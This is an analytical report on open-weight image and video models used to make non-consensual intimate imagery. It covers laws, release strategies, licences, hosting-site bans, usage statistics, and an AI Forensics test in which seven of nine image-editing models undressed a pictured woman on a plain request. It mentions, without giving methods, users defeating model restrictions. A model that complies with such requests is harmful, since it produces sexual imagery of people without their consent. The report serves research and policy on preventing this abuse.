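Some state laws go further. Kamachee and colleagues cite Arkansas's Act 827, from April 2025, which lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone has used to make deepfakes, if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". As with the European ban, the law's effect depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable" for a model that users can alter. The Arkansas provision can deter careless releases, but the state can't use it to block one in advance because it applies only after someone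 has made the images.

### Ways of releasing a model

Kamachee and colleagues describe a step between keeping a model private and publishing all of it. After a trial on its own servers, a company could publish only some of the network's layers and run the others itself. Users' computers would do part of the calculation and send the intermediate numbers to the company, which could then finish the calculation or refuse.

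This lets researchers study part of the network while the company keeps some control, but it takes away much of what people want from open weights. Users can't work offline, the company has to pay for computing, and private photographs, or data derived from them, may have to leave the user's machine. For most developers it would make more sense as a temporary stage than a permanent arrangement.

A company can also publish a less capable version of a model and keep the best one on its servers. Black Forest Labs does this with FLUX.2, probably for commercial reasons as much as for safety. Withholding the best version limits misuse only if the difference matters to the person misusing it, and a fake nude can humiliate someone even if it has imperfect hands or illegible street signs.

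Leaving photo editing out of a model would be a better-targeted restriction, because undressing tools depend on it. But after the release of Stable Diffusion 1, volunteers quickly found ways to make the model edit ordinary pictures into sexual ones, so a developer should expect this restriction to do little more than delay misuse.

Licences can require safeguards that the weights don't contain. Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence for FLUX.2 dev requires people who deploy the model to filter its output or review it by hand, and the company says it may check known deployers at random. Such a rule can work on a business that is publicly identifiable and could lose customers. It also gives the developer a clear reason to ask a hosting site to remove an app that breaks the terms. It doesn't work on a teenager with a downloaded copy, because the developer will never know about them.

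Licence wording alone seems to have little effect. The licence for Stable Video Diffusion, an open-weight model from Stability AI, devotes at least a paragraph to NCII, while Wan's doesn't mention it. Yet Stable Video Diffusion had the largest share of search hits in the sexual Reddit forums that Kamachee and colleagues examined. Its licence might have prevented further misuse, but people who wanted sexual video were still interested in the model.

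### Which video models people use for sexual content

The searches by Kamachee and colleagues covered ten families of video model, each with more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in a month in autumn 2025. The table gives results for five of them. In each cell, the first number is the family's share of hits for sexual content and the second is its share of other hits.

| Model family | Reddit | Models on CivitAI and an archive | Videos on CivitAI |
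|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 40.1%, 15.8% | 62.0%, 41.2% | 94.1%, 90.6% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5%, 24.0% | 7.8%, 8.8% | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0%, 8.7% | 15.9%, 23.7% | 4.9%, 3.3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5%, 10.9% | 5.9%, 2.5% | 1.0%, 6.1% |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2%, 4.4% | 0.7%, 13.6% | no data |

On every measure, two families account for more than three-quarters of the sexual hits.

Kamachee and colleagues name Wan, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately popular for sexual content. The evidence is consistent only for Wan, which makes up a larger share of the sexual hits than of the other hits in all three searches. The same is true of LTX-Video in one search, but in the other two its share of the sexual hits is far below its share of the other hits, so whether it belongs on the list depends on the site.

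Mochi 1 is an exception, with nearly 14% of the non-sexual hits for models on CivitAI and the archive but less than 1% of the sexual ones. Its developer reported filtering its training data but wrote less than a paragraph about it, much as Alibaba did for Wan. Better filtering might explain the difference, but so might the model's quality, the hardware it needs or the number of guides available for it.

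Kamachee and colleagues also searched Reddit for Grok Imagine, a video generator that xAI keeps on its own servers and deliberately allows to make sexual content. It accounted for 12.7% of the hits in sexual forums and a larger share of those in general forums. That was in November 2025, before people began widely using Grok to undress women in images, so the result is weak evidence of how safe the service later proved to be.

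### CivitAI's ban on real people

Hosting sites can remove a model from public view long after its developer has lost control of it. CivitAI is the most important hosting site for sexual image models. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors, it banned models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that the news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the making of pornographic deepfakes.

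Users then organised to save the models, archiving more than 5,000 of them and uploading them to Hugging Face, a much larger site that researchers and companies use to share AI models of every kind. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without explicit consent, but it removed the models slowly, leaving some available for nearly five months despite repeated requests.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of other models on the site for making pornographic pictures of female celebrities, with file names that made their purpose obvious. One video model of an actress was stored among others clearly intended for pornography, and its description referred to a film released when she was 15.

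The re-uploads show that a ban on one site can push models onto another, but they don't show that the ban failed. *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted 34,440 celebrity-tagged variants on CivitAI. If the two counts cover roughly the same kind of model, the 5,000 that moved to Hugging Face were about one in seven. They may well have been the most popular ones, and people may have saved others elsewhere. Still, a model of a particular actress would have been harder to find than before.

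Payment processors could put pressure on CivitAI because it takes money from customers. They have less influence over volunteers who run an archive for free. Any site that tries to enforce such a ban also has to recognise the banned models, and their names may not show what they do. In January 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched CivitAI and Hugging Face for terms that people often use as coded references to abusive content, and found more than 26,000 models. Some of these were probably harmless, because a term in a model's name doesn't show what the model does, and a host would have to run the models to find out.

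### Undressing tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also runs models for people who don't want to download them. Its "Spaces" are small web apps, mostly free, that anyone can open in a browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin report three tests of Spaces in *Unmoderated by Design*, an investigation published in July 2026 by the European non-profit AI Forensics.

They first collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, then had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users supplied. There were nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter to Hugging Face's Clément Delangue published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so about 15 had an output check. The code review would have missed any restriction built into the models.

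Bouchaud and Semenzin gave each of the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, with one plain request to undress her. Seven complied. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that ChatGPT and Gemini refuse such requests. The test was small, and the two models that didn't comply might have done so if the researchers had asked differently. But the researchers needed no attack or fine-tuning to get the other seven to comply, so the developers of those models can't blame later modification by users unless the Spaces were running altered versions.

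For the third test, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces and recorded what people asked for. The Spaces returned an error message every time instead of making a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Another AI model sorted the requests, and people checked a sample of the results.

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual requests | 73% of all requests | 790 |
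| Undressing or sexualising a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Sexual requests targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Requests involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Women were the targets in 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Hardly any involved a famous person, so blocking celebrities' names would have prevented very few. The researchers could not tell how many of the people pictured were real.

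The 73% figure is good evidence that people were trying to use ordinary editing tools for sexual purposes, but a poor estimate of how often they do so across Hugging Face. To protect privacy, Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded no accounts or addresses, so a few people could have sent many of the requests. The error messages may also have led some users to reword their requests and try again, and each attempt would have counted separately. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use, but that doesn't follow, since repeated requests could have inflated the figure.

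AI Forensics told Hugging Face about the findings before publication and took some of the company's feedback into account. It asks Hugging Face for better moderation and doesn't accuse it of creating the tools. Spaces are easier to moderate than downloads because they run on infrastructure that Hugging Face provides. The company could check images before users see them, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2.

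Hugging Face could also test the Spaces themselves. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can make NCII and ran it on Hugging Face, according to the group's project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). A host that used such a system would still have to decide what to do with a general-purpose editor that failed. Requiring an output filter would be more proportionate than removing the Space, since many people use these editors to restore old photographs or remove backgrounds.

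### Whether restricting one model helps

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which says that a company that restricts its model may lose customers and protect nobody, because people can make fake nudes with other models. For example, if seven of nine popular editing models will undress a person on request, someone refused by a tenth model can use one of those seven.

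How good the argument is depends on what people do when a model refuses them. Let $s$ be the share who switch to another model and succeed there, and $m$ the share who get past the restriction. The share who are stopped is

$$1 - s - m$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to use a new model to make a non-consensual intimate image. If 700 switch to another model and 150 get past the restriction, the remaining 150 don't make the image. The restriction can therefore be worthwhile even if most people find another way, and it would achieve nothing only if practically everyone did.

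Kamachee and colleagues give reasons to think that many people would not look for tools that are harder to find. Many of those who make NCII are teenagers, and most people use whatever is easiest to find. The OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarises a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, which found that YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to undressing apps between December 2025 and March 2026. People who arrive through a link on a mainstream site may not look much further if that link is removed.

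But those users were visiting apps, so a restriction in the base model's weights affects them only if it stops the app's maker. App makers have technical skill and a financial motive, and they need to get past a restriction only once to serve all their customers. Friction in the weights would therefore have to be much greater than friction in an app store or search engine to stop the same teenager. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how these apps reach users through their platforms, which is a good sign.

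The piracy research that Kamachee and colleagues cite has the same limitation. It found that people made more legal purchases when search engines removed links to pirated material or ranked piracy sites lower. This is evidence about making material harder to find, so it supports moderation by hosting sites and search engines more directly than changes to a model's weights.

Film pirates also have a lawful alternative. They can buy a film if they can't find a free copy, and the studies measure how many do. A boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful version to buy, so he might give up sooner or keep looking for longer, and we can't tell which from film sales. The harms also differ, because a film studio gains if piracy falls by a tenth, whereas a victim gains nothing if someone makes one picture of her instead of ten and shares it with the whole school.

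People's ability to switch to unrestricted models probably undermines restrictions most now, and this effect may weaken. Today's unrestricted image models are good enough for most abuse, so restricting a new one of similar quality would prevent little. Video models are still improving quickly. If the next generation is much more realistic and its developers restrict it well, people who turn to older models will get visibly worse results. One unrestricted model of the same quality would undo most of that benefit, which is a much better argument for a legal duty on every developer than for leaving the decision to each company.

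Kamachee and colleagues add that early releases shape later ones, because hobbyists build guides and add-ons around the first model that suits them and other developers then follow its example. They also warn of a race to the bottom if every company justifies its own release by pointing to the last careless one. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open models carried a similar risk that many small increases would add up.

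Restrictions have other benefits that don't depend on stopping determined people. They reduce the number of sexual pictures a model makes by accident, and they make intent easier to prove. Someone who downloads a model that readily undresses people can claim to have wanted it for something else, but that claim is harder to make for someone who trained an adapter to remove a restriction against this use.

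### Openness and small developers

None of this requires a ban on open weights, and Kamachee and colleagues don't propose one. They argue that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let outsiders do safety research. Most experiments on concept erasure and immunization, for example, were possible only because anyone could alter Stable Diffusion's weights. Outsiders can also check an open model's restrictions by trying to undo them, but they have to trust a private model's owner unless the owner gives them access.

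Safeguards burden some developers more than others. Kamachee and colleagues warn that staged release may be too demanding for academics and small companies, who may lack the servers to host a model for the public and the staff to monitor its use. Hiring an outside firm to run thousands of prompts and have people judge the images would also strain a university laboratory's budget.

European law makes some allowance for this. Safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system, and Article 99(6) of the AI Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two maximums, €35 million or 7% of turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a heavy but much smaller maximum fine of €140,000.

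Almost any developer can take some precautions. The Re-LAION-5B dataset already excludes the abuse images that LAION could identify, and several erasure methods take minutes or less. A small team could test each of its models before release by prompting it to undress a few synthetic adults. This would take an afternoon and would have exposed the problem in seven of the nine models on Hugging Face. If a model fails and the team lacks the resources to fix it, the team can share the weights privately with researchers it knows and publish the paper without the weights.
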